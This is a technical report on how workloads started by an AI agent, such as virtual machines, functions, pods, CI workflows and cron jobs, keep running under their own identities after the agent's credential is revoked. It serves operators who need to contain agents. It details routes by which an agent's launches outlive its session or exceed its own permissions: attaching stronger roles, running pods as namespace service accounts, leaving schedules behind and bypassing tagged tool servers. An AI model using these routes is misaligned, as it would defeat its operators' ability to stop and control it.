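# Compute workloads launched by an AI agent that run under their own identities

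## What does an agent launch, and under whose identity does it run?

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to decide what to do next, then does it by calling other programs and services. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, says that agents differ from chatbots, which produce text, in taking actions that the model chooses as it runs. Operators often give agents access to a cloud account or a code repository because some tasks, such as running a large test suite or converting an archive, need more computing power than the agent's own machine has or must be repeated every night.

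With that access, the agent can ask a platform to start a workload, meaning any running or scheduled piece of compute, from a rented virtual machine to a single entry in a schedule. Most workloads call other services under an identity separate from the agent's. Cloud providers designed them this way deliberately, and it is good design for ordinary software because nobody has to copy secret keys onto machines. As a side effect, a workload keeps its access after the agent that launched it has lost its own.

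### Credentials, identities and roles

A request to a cloud platform has to pass two checks, authentication and authorization. *How IAM works* describes both for Amazon Web Services (AWS). During authentication, the caller presents a credential, and AWS matches it to an identity that the account trusts. During authorization, AWS compares the details of the request (the action, the resource, who is asking, the time, the network address) with the account's policies, which are written rules about who may do what. AWS denies the request unless a policy allows it, and a single policy that denies it overrides any number that allow it. An agent can pass the first check and fail the second, for instance if its identity may read files but may not launch machines.

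The *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines an identity as the attributes that uniquely describe a subject in a given context, and a credential as the object that binds an identity to something its holder possesses and controls, such as a cryptographic key. NIST had human users in mind, but the definitions work well enough for software. The identity is the entry in the platform's records that permissions are attached to, and the credential is the proof that a caller may use that entry. One identity can have many credentials at once, and cancelling one doesn't change the identity, its permissions or the other credentials. The most important credential here is the launching credential, which is the key, token or session the agent used to ask a platform to start a workload.

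AWS and Google Cloud use the word "role" differently. AWS's *IAM roles* describes a role as an identity that has permissions but no password or permanent keys, and that doesn't belong to any one person. Any party listed as trusted in the role's policy can "assume" the role and receive temporary credentials for it. That party can be an AWS service, including one that runs customers' code. On Google Cloud, a role is a set of permissions that an administrator grants to an identity. The closest equivalent to an AWS role there is a service account, which Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* describes as an account for an application or workload rather than a person. Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across a cluster of machines, also has service accounts, which are separate from Google's. In this report, a "workload identity" is any identity under which a workload itself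 calls other services, such as an AWS role or either kind of service account.

Credentials for such identities are mostly short-lived tokens. On AWS they last from a few minutes to several hours, according to AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM*, after which they stop working. But the holder can request new ones, before or after the old ones expire, as long as it has permission. A token's lifetime is therefore a poor guide to how long the identity behind it will have access.

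### What "stopping the agent" can mean

"Stopping an agent" can mean ending its process, revoking its credential, or ending the work it started, and each can happen without the others.

Ending the process means killing the program in which the model makes its decisions. The agent then makes no further choices, but its credential stays valid until it expires, and any other program with a copy can keep using it. Withdrawing the credential makes the platform refuse every call, but the program may still be running and may well keep retrying. Ending the work means shutting down the machines, deleting the schedules and so on. If an operator does only that, the agent can still launch everything again.

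*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) examines what a process exit, a token revocation and an acknowledged cancellation each prove. A process exit proves that the observed process ended, but its authority may already have passed to remote tasks, other credentials or schedules. Revocation proves that the issuer no longer accepts a token, but credentials derived from that token may still work, and a provider may continue work it has already accepted. An acknowledged cancellation proves even less, because the common agent protocols treat cancellation as a request that the remote side will try to honor.

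The counterexample combines the three observations. An agent places a message in a durable queue, which holds messages until a worker handles them, and makes a reservation with a provider. The controller then receives a successful cancellation response, revokes the agent's token and sees the local process exit. Everything looks finished from the controller's side, but the message is still in the queue, and a remote worker can pick it up and turn the reservation into a completed action. This can happen without malice or malfunction if the agent handed off the work before the operator acted.

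### Five kinds of workload

A virtual machine is a rented computer that exists as software on a provider's hardware. On EC2, AWS's virtual machine service, a machine starts when someone with permission sends a launch request. By default, it runs until someone stops or terminates it, or until software on the machine shuts it down. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance state changes*, the customer pays for every second the machine is in the running state, even if it is idle, with a one-minute minimum. The launch request can name a role for the machine, usually called an instance role. AWS's *IAM roles for Amazon EC2* says that each machine can have only one role but any number of machines can share it, so an operator may not be able to tell from the role's name alone which machine made a call. Programs on the machine fetch temporary credentials for the role, which AWS rotates automatically,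 according to AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*. Google Cloud works similarly. The launcher needs a specific permission to attach a service account, which "acts as the resource's identity", according to Google Cloud's *Roles for service account authentication*.

A serverless function is code that the platform stores and runs on demand, on servers the customer never manages. A request, an event or a schedule starts each run. On Lambda, the AWS service for functions, a run gets three seconds by default and 30 minutes at most (older guides give 15), or 90 minutes for some kinds of call on a variant called Managed Instances, according to AWS's *Configure Lambda Event Function timeout*. AWS (2026) also offers durable functions, which save their progress between steps, and a multi-step execution of that kind can last up to a year. The time limit applies only to the run,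 and the stored code and its schedule stay in place until someone removes them. The function's identity is an execution role, which Lambda itself assumes whenever something invokes the function, without involving the launcher, according to AWS's *Defining Lambda Event Function permissions with an execution role*.

A pod, the smallest unit that Kubernetes runs, is one or more containers (packaged programs) placed together on a machine in the cluster. People and agents seldom start pods one at a time. They usually submit a Deployment, a declaration such as "three copies of this pod", and Kubernetes starts the pods and maintains that number. A pod may run for minutes or months, while the Deployment lasts until someone deletes it. Each pod runs under a Kubernetes service account. If the launcher doesn't name one, Kubernetes assigns the default account of the pod's namespace, which is a named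 partition of the cluster. According to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*, that account has almost no permissions, so what a forgotten pod can do inside the cluster depends heavily on whether somebody gave it an account with more. Kubernetes also gives the pod a short-lived token for its account and rotates it.

Continuous integration (CI) is the practice of building and testing code automatically as it changes. On GitHub, a CI workflow is a file in the repository that lists jobs and the events that start them, which can include a schedule. Scheduled workflows run from the repository's default branch, as often as every five minutes, according to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*. GitHub creates a new token for each job, with permissions limited to that repository, and the token expires when the job finishes. A job can run for up to six hours on GitHub's machines and up to five days on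 a customer's. The schedule has no such limit, although GitHub disables it in public repositories after 60 days without activity. The schedule also depends on the status of the user account that GitHub associates with the workflow, which is separate from the status of any job's token.

Cron is by far the oldest of the five. This program for Unix-like systems checks its tables of commands and times every minute and runs whatever is due. Each command runs as the user who owns the table, as Vixie (2012) explains in the manual page *crontab(5)*, except in system-wide tables, where each line specifies the user. A run ends when its command ends, but the line stays in the table until someone deletes it. The identity is an ordinary account on one server, and a cloud platform may have no record of it. The job can still reach beyond the server. The user's files may contain keys to other services, and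 if the server is a virtual machine with an instance role, the role's credentials are available to every application on it, which would include the cron job.

### An agent between 14:00 and 14:21

Suppose that at 14:00 an agent receives a credential valid for one hour. By 14:15 it has used it to start five workloads:

- a virtual machine with an instance role
- a function that runs every five minutes
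- a Kubernetes Deployment of three pods
- a CI workflow that runs every night
- a cron job on an existing server that other teams share

At 14:20 the operator notices something wrong and revokes the credential.

The example is simplified in three ways. One credential gives the agent access to all five places, whereas a real agent would more likely hold several, and the operator would have to revoke each. The revocation takes effect everywhere at once, which does not always happen in real systems. The operator also does nothing else, so the agent's process is still running, the user account behind the workflow is still active, and the roles and service accounts that the workloads use are unchanged.

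At 14:21 the agent's own new calls have stopped. If it tries to launch a sixth workload, the platform refuses at the authentication step. It gets the same refusal if it tries to list or delete the five it has already launched, so the revocation has also taken away the agent's ability to clean up after itself. (If the operator was counting on the agent to do that, 14:20 was too early.)

None of the five workloads has stopped.

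| Workload | Identity it uses | State at 14:21 | What happens next, with no call from the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | Instance role | Running | Runs on until someone or something shuts it down |
| Function | Execution role | Idle between runs | Runs at 14:25 and every five minutes after that |
| Deployment | The pods' service account | Three pods running | Kubernetes keeps three pods running |
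| CI workflow | A new GitHub token for each job | Has never run | Runs for the first time tonight |
| Cron job | The user who owns the table | Waiting | Runs at the next minute that matches its schedule |

A search for running processes at that moment would find only the virtual machine and the pods. The other three exist as stored instructions, and the CI workflow has not yet produced any logs. Zhu and Wang note that a cron trigger can still act when every process in a system is passive. An operator at 14:21 therefore needs to establish that nothing will run later, which a search for running processes cannot show.

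If a workload had instead used a copy of the launching credential, its calls to other services would have begun to fail at 14:20, along with the agent's. A virtual machine in that position would still be running and costing money, but it could do much less. In the example, the agent gave its workloads their own identities, as the platforms encourage, so revoking the credential did not affect them. All five would also have kept running if the credential had been left to expire at 15:00.

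## Why do virtual machines and serverless functions outlive the credential that launched them?

A cloud platform checks the launching credential when it creates a virtual machine or a function, and after that the workload no longer depends on that credential. The workload calls other services with tokens for its own identity, and the platform renews those tokens without checking who launched the workload. AWS, Google Cloud and Azure all work this way, but they differ in what a launcher needs to attach an identity and in what happens to that identity when someone deletes the workload.

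### What the platform checks at launch

To create the function in the 14:00 example, the agent sends AWS a CreateFunction request that names the role the function should run under. According to AWS's *How to use the PassRole permission with IAM roles*, AWS then checks that the agent has permission to create functions and the iam:PassRole permission, which lets it pass that particular role to a service. If the agent lacks either, AWS refuses the request. iam:PassRole is an example of an attach permission, the right to give a workload a particular identity at launch.

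AWS checks iam:PassRole, which can't be called directly, whenever a request creates a resource with a role or gives an existing resource a different one. The role must belong to the same account as the caller, and its trust policy (the list of parties that may assume it) must name the service that will use it. If the trust policy omits the service, AWS sometimes creates the resource anyway, but the service can't act under the role.

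Once the request succeeds, the role is part of the function's configuration, and the function no longer depends on the agent's own permissions. AWS's *Defining Lambda function permissions with an execution role* explains that the trust policy letting Lambda assume the role at each invocation must name the Lambda service. The policy doesn't have to name the function's creator. AWS says that for most services, a user passes the role once, during setup, and not every time the service assumes it. So if the operator had revoked the agent's iam:PassRole permission at 14:20, the agent could not have attached the role to anything new, but the existing function would have kept it.

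Virtual machines on EC2 work in much the same way, except that a container called an instance profile holds the role and makes its credentials available on the machine. A launcher who uses AWS's web console hardly notices the profile, but an agent calling the API has to give the profile's name instead of the role's. AWS's *Use an IAM role to grant permissions to applications* gives an example with a role called Get-pics. An administrator creates the role, allows it to read one storage bucket of photos, and writes a trust policy that lets only EC2 machines assume it. A developer then launches a machine with that role, and a program on the machine fetches temporary credentials and reads the photos, though the developer never receives access to the bucket.

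An agent with permission to launch machines but no attach permission can still start a machine that has no role. That machine costs money like any other, but it has far less access to the rest of the account. (Every EC2 machine also has a built-in identity role, which AWS says only a few of its services accept.)

Google Cloud requires the same pair of permissions under different names. The launcher needs permission to create the resource, plus iam.serviceAccounts.actAs on the service account it attaches. Google Cloud's *Attach service accounts to resources* says that for most kinds of resource, nobody can change the attached account after creation. Virtual machines are an exception, and AWS also allows a role to be attached to a running machine. An investigator therefore can't assume that a machine still has the identity it started with.

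When someone uses actAs to attach an account, Google Cloud writes an audit log entry that includes the caller's email address. AWS does not log iam:PassRole itself, so the evidence of the attachment is in the log entry for the request that created or changed the resource, such as CreateFunction.

On Google Cloud, permission to attach a service account to a resource is separate from permission to use the account directly. The standard Service Account User role lets its holder attach an account, but Google Cloud says it doesn't let the holder create tokens for that account. An agent with only this role can't make calls as the service account from its own process, but it can start a machine whose code makes them. Such an agent therefore has an ordinary reason to launch a workload, since that is how it gets work done under the service account's identity.

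### How the workload gets its tokens

A virtual machine gets its credentials from the metadata service, a local address that programs on the machine can query. AWS makes new credentials available there at least five minutes before the old ones expire. A program that keeps a copy has to fetch the new set before the old one expires, but AWS's software libraries do this automatically, so the developer, or an agent writing the code, may never have to think about credentials.

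Administrators can set a maximum session duration on an AWS role, but AWS states that this maximum does not apply to the credentials a machine receives for its role. If the maximum is one hour, a person or program that assumes the role directly has to assume it again after an hour, while a machine with the same role keeps receiving new credentials for as long as it runs and has the role.

Google Cloud's metadata server works on a similar cycle. The token in Google Cloud's sample response has 3,599 seconds left, or about an hour. The server caches each token until five minutes before it expires, and a program that requests one after that gets a new token.

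A Lambda function gets the credentials it needs to call other services from its execution role, so its code contains none, according to AWS's *Load credentials for a Node.js Lambda function*. On Cloud Run, Google's service for running code on demand, the launcher assigns a service account when deploying the code. Google's libraries then get access tokens automatically, and code that doesn't use those libraries can request tokens from the metadata server, according to Google Cloud's *Introduction to service identity*.

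According to Google Cloud's instructions for responding to compromised credentials, a short-lived service account token, once issued, no longer depends on the credential or permission used to create it. Nobody can revoke such a token individually, and it stays valid until it expires, which takes up to 60 minutes by default and up to 12 hours if an administrator has allowed longer lifetimes. Disabling the service account, among other measures, can still block it.

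That rule concerns a single token, but a workload can also renew its token. Without renewal, an operator who had revoked the launching credential could wait for every existing token to expire, which would take an hour, or twelve at worst. With renewal, the workload can have a second token before the first expires. The platform issues the second token because the workload still exists and has its identity attached, and the launching credential plays no part in issuing either token.

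### Azure identities and what deletion does to them

Azure's equivalent of a role or service account for workloads is a managed identity, which comes in two kinds. A system-assigned identity belongs to one resource, such as a virtual machine. Azure creates the identity when someone enables it on that resource, and removes it and its credentials when someone deletes the resource, according to Microsoft's *Explore managed identities*. A user-assigned identity is a separate resource that any number of machines can share. An administrator usually creates it in advance, and it remains after all the machines are gone, until someone deletes it.

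The permissions needed at launch also differ. According to Microsoft's *Managed identities for Azure resources frequently asked questions*, enabling a system-assigned identity requires only write permission on the resource. Attaching a user-assigned identity requires both write permission on the resource and permission to assign that identity.

An agent that can create machines can give each one a system-assigned identity without further approval, but that identity starts with no permissions. Granting them requires a powerful administrative role, either Owner or User Access Administrator, so an agent without one of those roles gets a machine whose identity can do very little. A user-assigned identity can be riskier because it normally has its permissions already, and they take effect as soon as the agent attaches it to a machine.

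Agents are likely to end up with user-assigned identities. Microsoft's *Managed identity best practice recommendations* favors them where resources are created and deleted quickly, because creating many system-assigned identities in a short time can exceed Azure's rate limits. An agent that starts fifty machines for an afternoon's work fits that description. But the same document recommends system-assigned identities where the permissions should disappear along with the resource, or where the logs need to show which resource did something. Both would help an operator clean up after an agent.

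Deleting a machine or an identity doesn't end all access immediately, either. Microsoft says that when someone deletes a managed identity, the resource that used it can't request new tokens, but existing tokens stay valid until they expire. Some services look the identity up again and refuse the request, while others, including Azure's role-based permission system, keep accepting the token. Azure also caches managed identity tokens for around 24 hours and offers no way to force an early refresh, so a change to an identity's permissions can take several hours to take effect.

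### Why a workload can do more than its launcher

AWS can make later calls depend on the original caller. AWS's *Forward access sessions* (2025) gives the example of an encrypted file. A role called data-reader requests the file from Amazon S3, AWS's storage service, and S3 has to call a separate key service to decrypt it. S3 forwards data-reader's identity with that call, and the key service checks the identity again. If data-reader is allowed to read the file but not to use the key, the download fails.

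AWS lists forward access sessions as unsupported for Lambda. If Lambda used them, a function could do only what the agent could do, and presumably only while the agent was still authorized. It's hard to see how they could work for scheduled functions, though, because AWS makes a forwarded request only after a service has received a request from a caller, and the agent hasn't made one when a schedule starts the function at 03:00.

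When an agent calls CloudFormation, the AWS service that builds groups of resources from a template, the service can act under the agent's own authority or a role's. If the agent names no role, it must have the permissions needed for the resources in the template. If it supplies a role, CloudFormation assumes that role and works under it, according to AWS's *Forward access sessions (FAS) requests and permission evaluation*.

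With an attached role, the launcher's own limits stay behind. AWS has two kinds of limit that operators might reasonably put on an agent. A permissions boundary sets the maximum that a user or role can be allowed to do. A session policy narrows a single temporary session, so that two sessions of the same role can have different permissions. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* explains that the caller's effective permissions are the intersection of all the policies that apply. Leaving aside permissions that a resource's own policy grants, this gives for an agent working in a role session:

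$$\text{agent} = P_a \cap B_a \cap S_a \cap O$$

Here $P_a$ is what the agent's role allows, $B_a$ is the boundary on that role, $S_a$ is the session policy, and $O$ is the set of organization-wide limits on the account. For a function that the agent launched:

$$\text{function} = P_w \cap B_w \cap O$$

$P_w$ and $B_w$ belong to the execution role. Neither $B_a$ nor $S_a$ appears in the second line. If the session policy stops the agent from deleting stored files but the execution role allows deletion, the function can still delete them. Only the organization-wide limits apply to both the agent and the function, because AWS enforces them on every user and role in the account.

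AWS applies the agent's boundary and session policy when it checks iam:PassRole at launch, so a session policy that doesn't allow the agent to pass any role will stop it from attaching one. They can restrict which roles the agent may attach, but not what those roles may do afterwards.

AWS's documentation illustrates the resulting gap with a user called Alice, who is allowed to launch machines and work with S3 but has no access to databases or the permissions system. If she passes a stronger role to a machine, she can log in to the machine, obtain the role's credentials and access both. Microsoft gives a similar example, also with a user called Alice. She has no access to a storage account but is allowed to run code in an automated workflow whose identity can read and write there, so in practice she can too. Both companies use the example to warn administrators about which identities they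 let people attach or run code under.

AWS also gives an example in which the excess authority is deliberate. An administrator, María, lets a colleague, Zhang, create new users. Zhang's own boundary gives him no access to S3, but he can create a user who has it. AWS comments that María is in effect trusting Zhang with S3. Likewise, whoever grants an agent an attach permission is trusting the agent with everything the attached identity can do, even if the agent's own permissions look modest.

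Several Google Cloud services used to let people attach a service account without having permission to act as it, which Google Cloud says could give users "elevated, non-obvious permissions". On App Engine, for example, anyone who could deploy an application could run it as the service's default account. Google now requires that permission, but the old behavior remains in organizations where people had been relying on it, until an administrator turns it off. The default accounts for App Engine and for virtual machines also automatically receive the Editor role, which Google describes as highly permissive and advises against using in production. In an organization that still has both the old behavior and default accounts with the Editor role, an agent could launch a data-processing job with broad access to the project, even though nobody had decided to give the job any access.

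A workload can also have less authority than its launcher. When someone creates a function in the Lambda console, AWS by default gives it a new role that can do little more than write logs. An agent with wide permissions can therefore launch an almost harmless function. An operator can't infer much about what workloads can do from the agent's permissions, and has to look up each attached identity.

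### Why a short-lived function keeps starting

A function's time limit ends only the current run. A trigger, which is a schedule or event, can start the function again later with no action by the launcher, so the limit doesn't necessarily make a function safer than a virtual machine.

At each scheduled time, the trigger invokes the function. For each run, the platform assumes the execution role, gives the code new credentials and runs it. The trigger remains after the run ends, so the function can run again even if the previous run's credentials have expired.

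A function needs one kind of permission to start and another for what it does while running, and the agent's launching credential supplies neither. The execution role covers what the function does. The permission to start it can come from a policy attached to the function itself, as with AWS IoT Core, where a rule can run a function when a connected device sends a message. Whoever creates the rule passes no role, and AWS says they don't need iam:PassRole. An agent that isn't allowed to attach roles might therefore still be able to set up a new trigger for a function that someone else created, if it can create rules and the function's policy allows those rules to invoke it.

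Event sources can depend on the agent even less. Through a stored connection called an event source mapping, Lambda can watch a stream of incoming data and pass the records to a function in batches. AWS says Lambda reads the stream under the function's own execution role. Lambda continues to start the function as long as new data arrives and the connection and role remain in place. The data may come from customers or sensors unrelated to the agent.

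On Google Cloud, a trigger can have an identity too. Users can attach a service account to resources such as Cloud Scheduler jobs, which start tasks at set times, and Pub/Sub subscriptions, which deliver messages. A scheduled function may therefore involve two service accounts, one attached to the schedule and another to the function. An operator who examines only the function would miss the schedule's account.

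### The machine and the function after 14:21

In the example, suppose the agent launched the virtual machine at 14:05 and created the function at 14:10, and the operator revoked the launching credential at 14:20. Assume that each set of the machine's role credentials lasts six hours, that AWS supplies the next set exactly five minutes before the old one expires, and that nobody changes or stops either workload.

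| Time | Virtual machine | Function |
|---|---|---|
| 14:25 | Running on its first set of role credentials, valid until 20:05 | First run since the revocation |
| 15:00 | Still on the first set | 8th run |
| 16:00 | Still on the first set | 20th run |
| 20:00 | Second set available | 68th run |
| 02:00 | On its third set | 140th run |
| 14:20 the next day | On its fifth set | 288th run |

Neither workload changes its behavior after 15:00, when the launching credential would have expired anyway. The machine uses a single set of credentials all afternoon, so if the operator found it still making calls at 19:00, it could in principle be using a leftover token that had not yet expired. At 20:06 that is no longer possible, because the first set has expired and the machine is making calls with the second.

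The function is harder to notice. If each run takes two seconds, its 288 daily runs total less than ten minutes of computing. It runs for two seconds out of every 300, so someone who lists running processes at a random moment has a 1 in 150 chance of seeing it.

The timeline would continue in the same way the next day and the next month, whatever happened to the launching credential. It would change if the machine's software shut the machine down, or if someone deleted a workload, removed its trigger or took away its identity's permissions.

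### The reason for the separation, and its cost with agents

Without workload identities, someone would have to put secret keys on every machine. AWS says this is difficult to do securely, especially for machines that AWS creates for a customer, such as replacements in a group that grows and shrinks with demand. Someone would also have to update every machine whenever the keys changed.

Staff turnover would cause the same trouble. If a company's payment system ran under the account of the engineer who launched it, the system would fail when the company closed that account. Companies would then be reluctant to close accounts or replace old keys, which would leave them less secure. If the system runs under a role instead, the company can close the engineer's account as soon as the engineer leaves, without interrupting payments.

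The separation also lets one person set a workload's permissions and another launch it. On Azure, an administrator can create a user-assigned identity and grant its permissions in advance. According to Microsoft, the people who create machines then need only the right to assign that identity, not the right to create identities or grant permissions. Similarly, the developer in the Get-pics example can deploy a program that reads the photos without being able to read them personally.

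This assumes that the organization wants the workload to continue after its launcher is gone. That is usually true when an engineer leaves, because colleagues know about the payment system and have agreed to look after it. But an operator who revokes an agent's credential in the middle of a task usually wants to stop what the agent is doing, and perhaps nobody else knows what it has launched. The platform cannot distinguish the two situations, because in both the launcher's credential no longer works and the workload's own identity is still valid.

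Agents also increase the number of launches. AWS advises customers to assume that an agent may use any permission it has, in ways they can't predict, and notes that an agent can make thousands of calls in seconds. People often give agents roles designed for humans, with broad permissions that were acceptable because a person would exercise judgment. An engineer who remembered each machine may have used the attach permission in such a role a few times a month, but an agent could use it dozens of times before anyone looked.

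Some of the newer controls for agents also cover the launch but not what the launched workload does afterward. AWS runs servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to tools, and one of them gives agents access to more than 15,000 AWS operations. AWS marks each request that passes through these servers, so a customer can, for example, let an agent read files but not delete them, even if the developer whose credentials it uses is allowed to delete them. The mark is absent when an agent bypasses the server and calls AWS directly from a command line. A function the agent launched would normally call AWS directly too, under its execution role, so a rule that depends on the mark would not restrict it.

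Tying every workload's lifetime to its launcher's credential would be a poor remedy, even for agents. Operators give agents credentials that last an hour partly because short lifetimes are safer, but some of the work agents launch takes longer than that. If an agent starts a six-hour archive conversion at 14:05 and its credential expires at 15:00, the operator probably wants the conversion to continue. If the credential is instead revoked at 14:20 because something has gone wrong, the same operator might want the conversion to stop at once. Because the conversion runs under its own attached identity, it continues in both cases.

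## Do Kubernetes pods, CI workflows and cron jobs behave the same way?

Pods, CI workflows and cron jobs mostly behave the same way. Kubernetes, GitHub, GitLab and Linux all check the agent's authority when it sets up a workload, and the workload doesn't need the launching credential when it later runs. Some CI schedules do depend on a person's account, which the platform checks before each run. But revoking one of the account's tokens doesn't close the account, so those schedules also survive the revocation at 14:20.

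### Who creates the pods

Suppose the agent in the example submitted its Deployment of three pods at 14:12. The request went to the API server, which handles every request to a Kubernetes cluster. The API server authenticated the agent and checked that it was allowed to create Deployments in that namespace. It then stored the Deployment, and the agent had nothing more to do.

Controllers, rather than the agent, requested the pods. A controller is a program that compares the declared state with the actual state and acts on any difference. The Deployment controller created a ReplicaSet, an object that records how many copies should exist, and the ReplicaSet controller created three pods. If one of them disappears at 03:00, the ReplicaSet controller requests a replacement. The API server then checks whether the controller may create pods and does not need to look up the agent. A CronJob, Kubernetes'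 own kind of schedule, works the same way with different controllers. At each scheduled time, one controller creates a Job and another creates the Job's pod.

The controllers use their own credentials, not the agent's, and an administrator's cluster settings determine whether they share one. A Trend Micro security benchmark recommends a setting that gives each controller a separate service account in a system namespace, so that each has only the permissions it needs. The setting is off by default, and the controllers then share one credential.

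If the cluster keeps an audit log, the entry for the 03:00 pod therefore lists a controller as the creator. The agent appears only in the entry for the Deployment, from thirteen hours earlier.

In Kubernetes, an object's owner is another object in the cluster, never a person or an agent. Each pod in a Deployment lists a ReplicaSet as its owner, and the ReplicaSet lists the Deployment. Deleting the Deployment also deletes the ReplicaSet and the pods by default, but if someone deletes only a pod, the ReplicaSet controller replaces it. Deleting the agent's user account affects none of these objects, because the agent doesn't own them.

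Deleting the agent's account may not permanently remove its permissions. Kubernetes grants permissions to user names, and its *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that anyone who creates a user with the same name as a deleted one can inherit all of the deleted user's rights. If an operator retires an agent called build-agent and later sets up a new one with the same name, the new agent may get all of the old one's permissions unless somebody has removed the old grants.

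### Why creating a pod gives access to the namespace's service accounts

AWS and Google Cloud require an attach permission before a launcher can give a workload an identity. Kubernetes has no such permission in its standard access rules. A pod can run as any service account in its namespace, so permission to create workloads there implicitly grants the access of all of those accounts.

The ServiceAccount admission controller, part of the Kubernetes API server, handles a pod's identity when the pod is requested. According to Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts*, the controller rejects a pod that names a nonexistent account, but it doesn't check whether the requester has any right to use the account.

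A Kubernetes namespace might contain a service account called db-admin that can read and delete the team's database records through the cluster. An agent that only has permission to create Deployments in that namespace can create one whose pods run as db-admin, and those pods can then delete the records. The agent doesn't need permission to create pods, because the ReplicaSet controller creates them.

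The same applies to stored secrets and configuration in the namespace, which a pod can mount as files. The Kubernetes documentation says that "boundaries within a namespace should be considered weak" and recommends separate namespaces for resources that need different levels of trust. An agent would then have a namespace containing only service accounts that the operator is willing to let it use. An administrator can also install admission rules that restrict which accounts a given user's pods may name. These rules have to cover Deployments and CronJobs as well as pods, because a controller, rather than the user, requests the pods for those workloads.

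### How a pod gets and keeps its token

Kubernetes delivers a service account token to a pod as a file. The admission controller adds a "projected volume" to the pod's definition. This is a directory that Kubernetes fills with the token and data from other sources. An administrator can turn this off for a pod or a service account, and a pod that never calls the API server works the same without the token.

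The kubelet, the program that runs pods on each machine in the cluster, obtains the token. Kubernetes' design document *KEP-1205* specifies that the kubelet uses its own credentials to request tokens for the pods on its machine, and that those tokens must be bound to a pod. The token contains the names and unique IDs of the pod and the service account.

By default the token lasts an hour. The kubelet requests a new one when the old one has used 80% of its lifetime or is more than 24 hours old, according to Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods*. The pods that started at 14:12 get their first renewal after about 48 minutes, at 15:00, when the launching credential would have expired. By 14:12 the next day, each pod is on roughly its thirtieth token. The program in the pod has to read the new token from the file, and the documentation suggests rereading it about every five minutes.

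A token can remain valid for much longer than one hour, though. The sample token on the same page expires 365 days after it was issued, and a second field marks a time about an hour after issue. Clusters can extend the standard token this way so that older programs that read the file only once don't break. The API server then accepts the token after the first hour but records a warning. In such a cluster, a copied token may stay usable for as long as the pod exists, up to a year, even though the kubelet has replaced it many times.

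### What deleting the pod does to its token

Kubernetes has no specific mechanism for revoking a pod's token, so an operator who no longer trusts a token has to delete the pod it is bound to. Each time a program presents a bound token, the API server checks whether the pod still exists with the same unique ID. If the pod is gone, the server refuses the request even if the token hasn't expired. If the pod is still shutting down, the server stops accepting the token 60 seconds after the deletion time recorded on the pod.

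The unique ID prevents a replacement pod from making an old token valid again, even if the new pod has the same name, but the replacement gets its own token. If the operator deletes one of the agent's three pods at 14:30, that pod's token stops working within about a minute of the pod's deletion time, while a fourth pod starts and receives a new token for the same service account. As long as the Deployment exists, deleting pods changes which tokens are valid without reducing what the workload can do.

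Deleting the service account has a wider effect because it invalidates every token for the account at the API server. The admission controller also rejects new pods that name the account, so the Deployment can't replace pods that die. Existing pods keep running at the usual cost but can't call the API server. Deleting the default account is less effective because Kubernetes recreates it in every active namespace, and the Deployment can then start new pods under it again.

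Outside services may keep accepting a pod's token after someone deletes the pod. A cluster can act as an identity provider by publishing the public keys that other systems use to check its tokens. Those systems can check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the cluster, but deleting the pod changes neither. One of Kubernetes' examples is a token intended for a service called vault, with a lifetime of two hours. If the kubelet obtained such a token at 14:12 and the operator deleted the pod at 14:30, a service that checks only the signature and expiry time would accept the token until 16:12.

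To close that gap, the outside service can send the token to the cluster's TokenReview interface, which runs the same checks as the API server. According to the Kubernetes documentation, services must do this if they need assurance that the pod still exists. The service must be able to reach the cluster for this to work. The gap matters only if a copy of the token has left the pod, or if the pod has already exchanged it for something else, such as a cloud session with its own expiry time. An outside service that checks a token's intended recipient should refuse the pod's standard token, because it names the API server as the recipient.

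Some service account tokens are not tied to a pod. Anyone with permission to create token requests can issue tokens for existing service accounts, and a user can still create a stored token that never expires. Kubernetes advises against stored tokens when short-lived ones would work. It automatically invalidates old auto-generated tokens after a year without use, but this cleanup normally excludes tokens created by hand. If the agent created a stored token at 14:13, the token would still work after the Deployment and all its pods were deleted. To revoke it, the operator would have to delete either the secret that holds it or the service account.

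### CI jobs and the repository's identity

A CI workflow starts with a commit. Scheduled workflows run from the repository's default branch, so the agent can launch one only if it can get a commit onto that branch. Some repositories let anyone with write access do this, while others require a second person to approve the change, which gives the team a chance to notice the schedule before it runs.

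When someone turns on GitHub's CI system in a repository, GitHub installs an app there. It then creates a token for each job, called GITHUB_TOKEN, which authenticates as that installation rather than as a user. The app stays installed whatever happens to the agent's credential, so GitHub can keep issuing new tokens every night.

A job on a customer's own machines can outlast its token, because GitHub can refresh the token for only 24 hours. For longer jobs, GitHub recommends another method, such as a personal access token, which belongs to a user. A job that relies on a personal access token loses that access when someone revokes the token.

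To prevent accidental loops, GitHub doesn't start new workflows for most events that a job causes with its `GITHUB_TOKEN`. For example, if a job uses the token to push code, a workflow that normally runs on every push won't run. The two exceptions are `workflow_dispatch` and `repository_dispatch`, which exist to start workflows on request. A pull request that a job opens can also create runs, but they wait until someone with write access approves them.

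A workflow can also start when another one finishes, and a chain can run up to three levels past the first workflow. The later workflow can use secrets and a token with write access even if the earlier one couldn't. An operator tracing what the agent started therefore can't assume that a workflow has no more access than the one that triggered it.

Someone with no connection to the agent can start a workflow. GitHub lets workflows run when a person comments on an issue, edits the project's wiki or stars the repository. An agent could leave behind an unscheduled workflow that a stranger triggers months later by starring the repository.

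### Tokens that a job exchanges for cloud access

GITHUB_TOKEN works only with GitHub. A job that needs to reach a cloud account can use OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard by which one service vouches for an identity to another. An administrator first tells the cloud which jobs to trust. After that, the nightly job gets access in three steps:

1. The job asks GitHub for a signed token describing where the job comes from.
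2. The job presents the token to the cloud provider, which checks the signature and compares the contents with the administrator's conditions.
3. If they match, the provider gives the job temporary credentials for a role.

The most important part of the token is its subject. By default, GitHub builds it from the repository and one other detail, such as the branch. GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* gives the example `repo:octo-org/octo-repo:ref:refs/heads/demo-branch`. If the job uses a deployment environment, such as Production, the subject contains the environment instead of the branch.

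The subject doesn't identify a person. GitHub puts the account that initiated the run in a separate field, the actor, which the cloud provider ignores unless the administrator has written a condition for it. A typical condition checks the repository and branch, so the cloud accepts tonight's job because of where its file is stored, and a workflow the agent added at 14:13 gets the same cloud access as one the team wrote two years ago.

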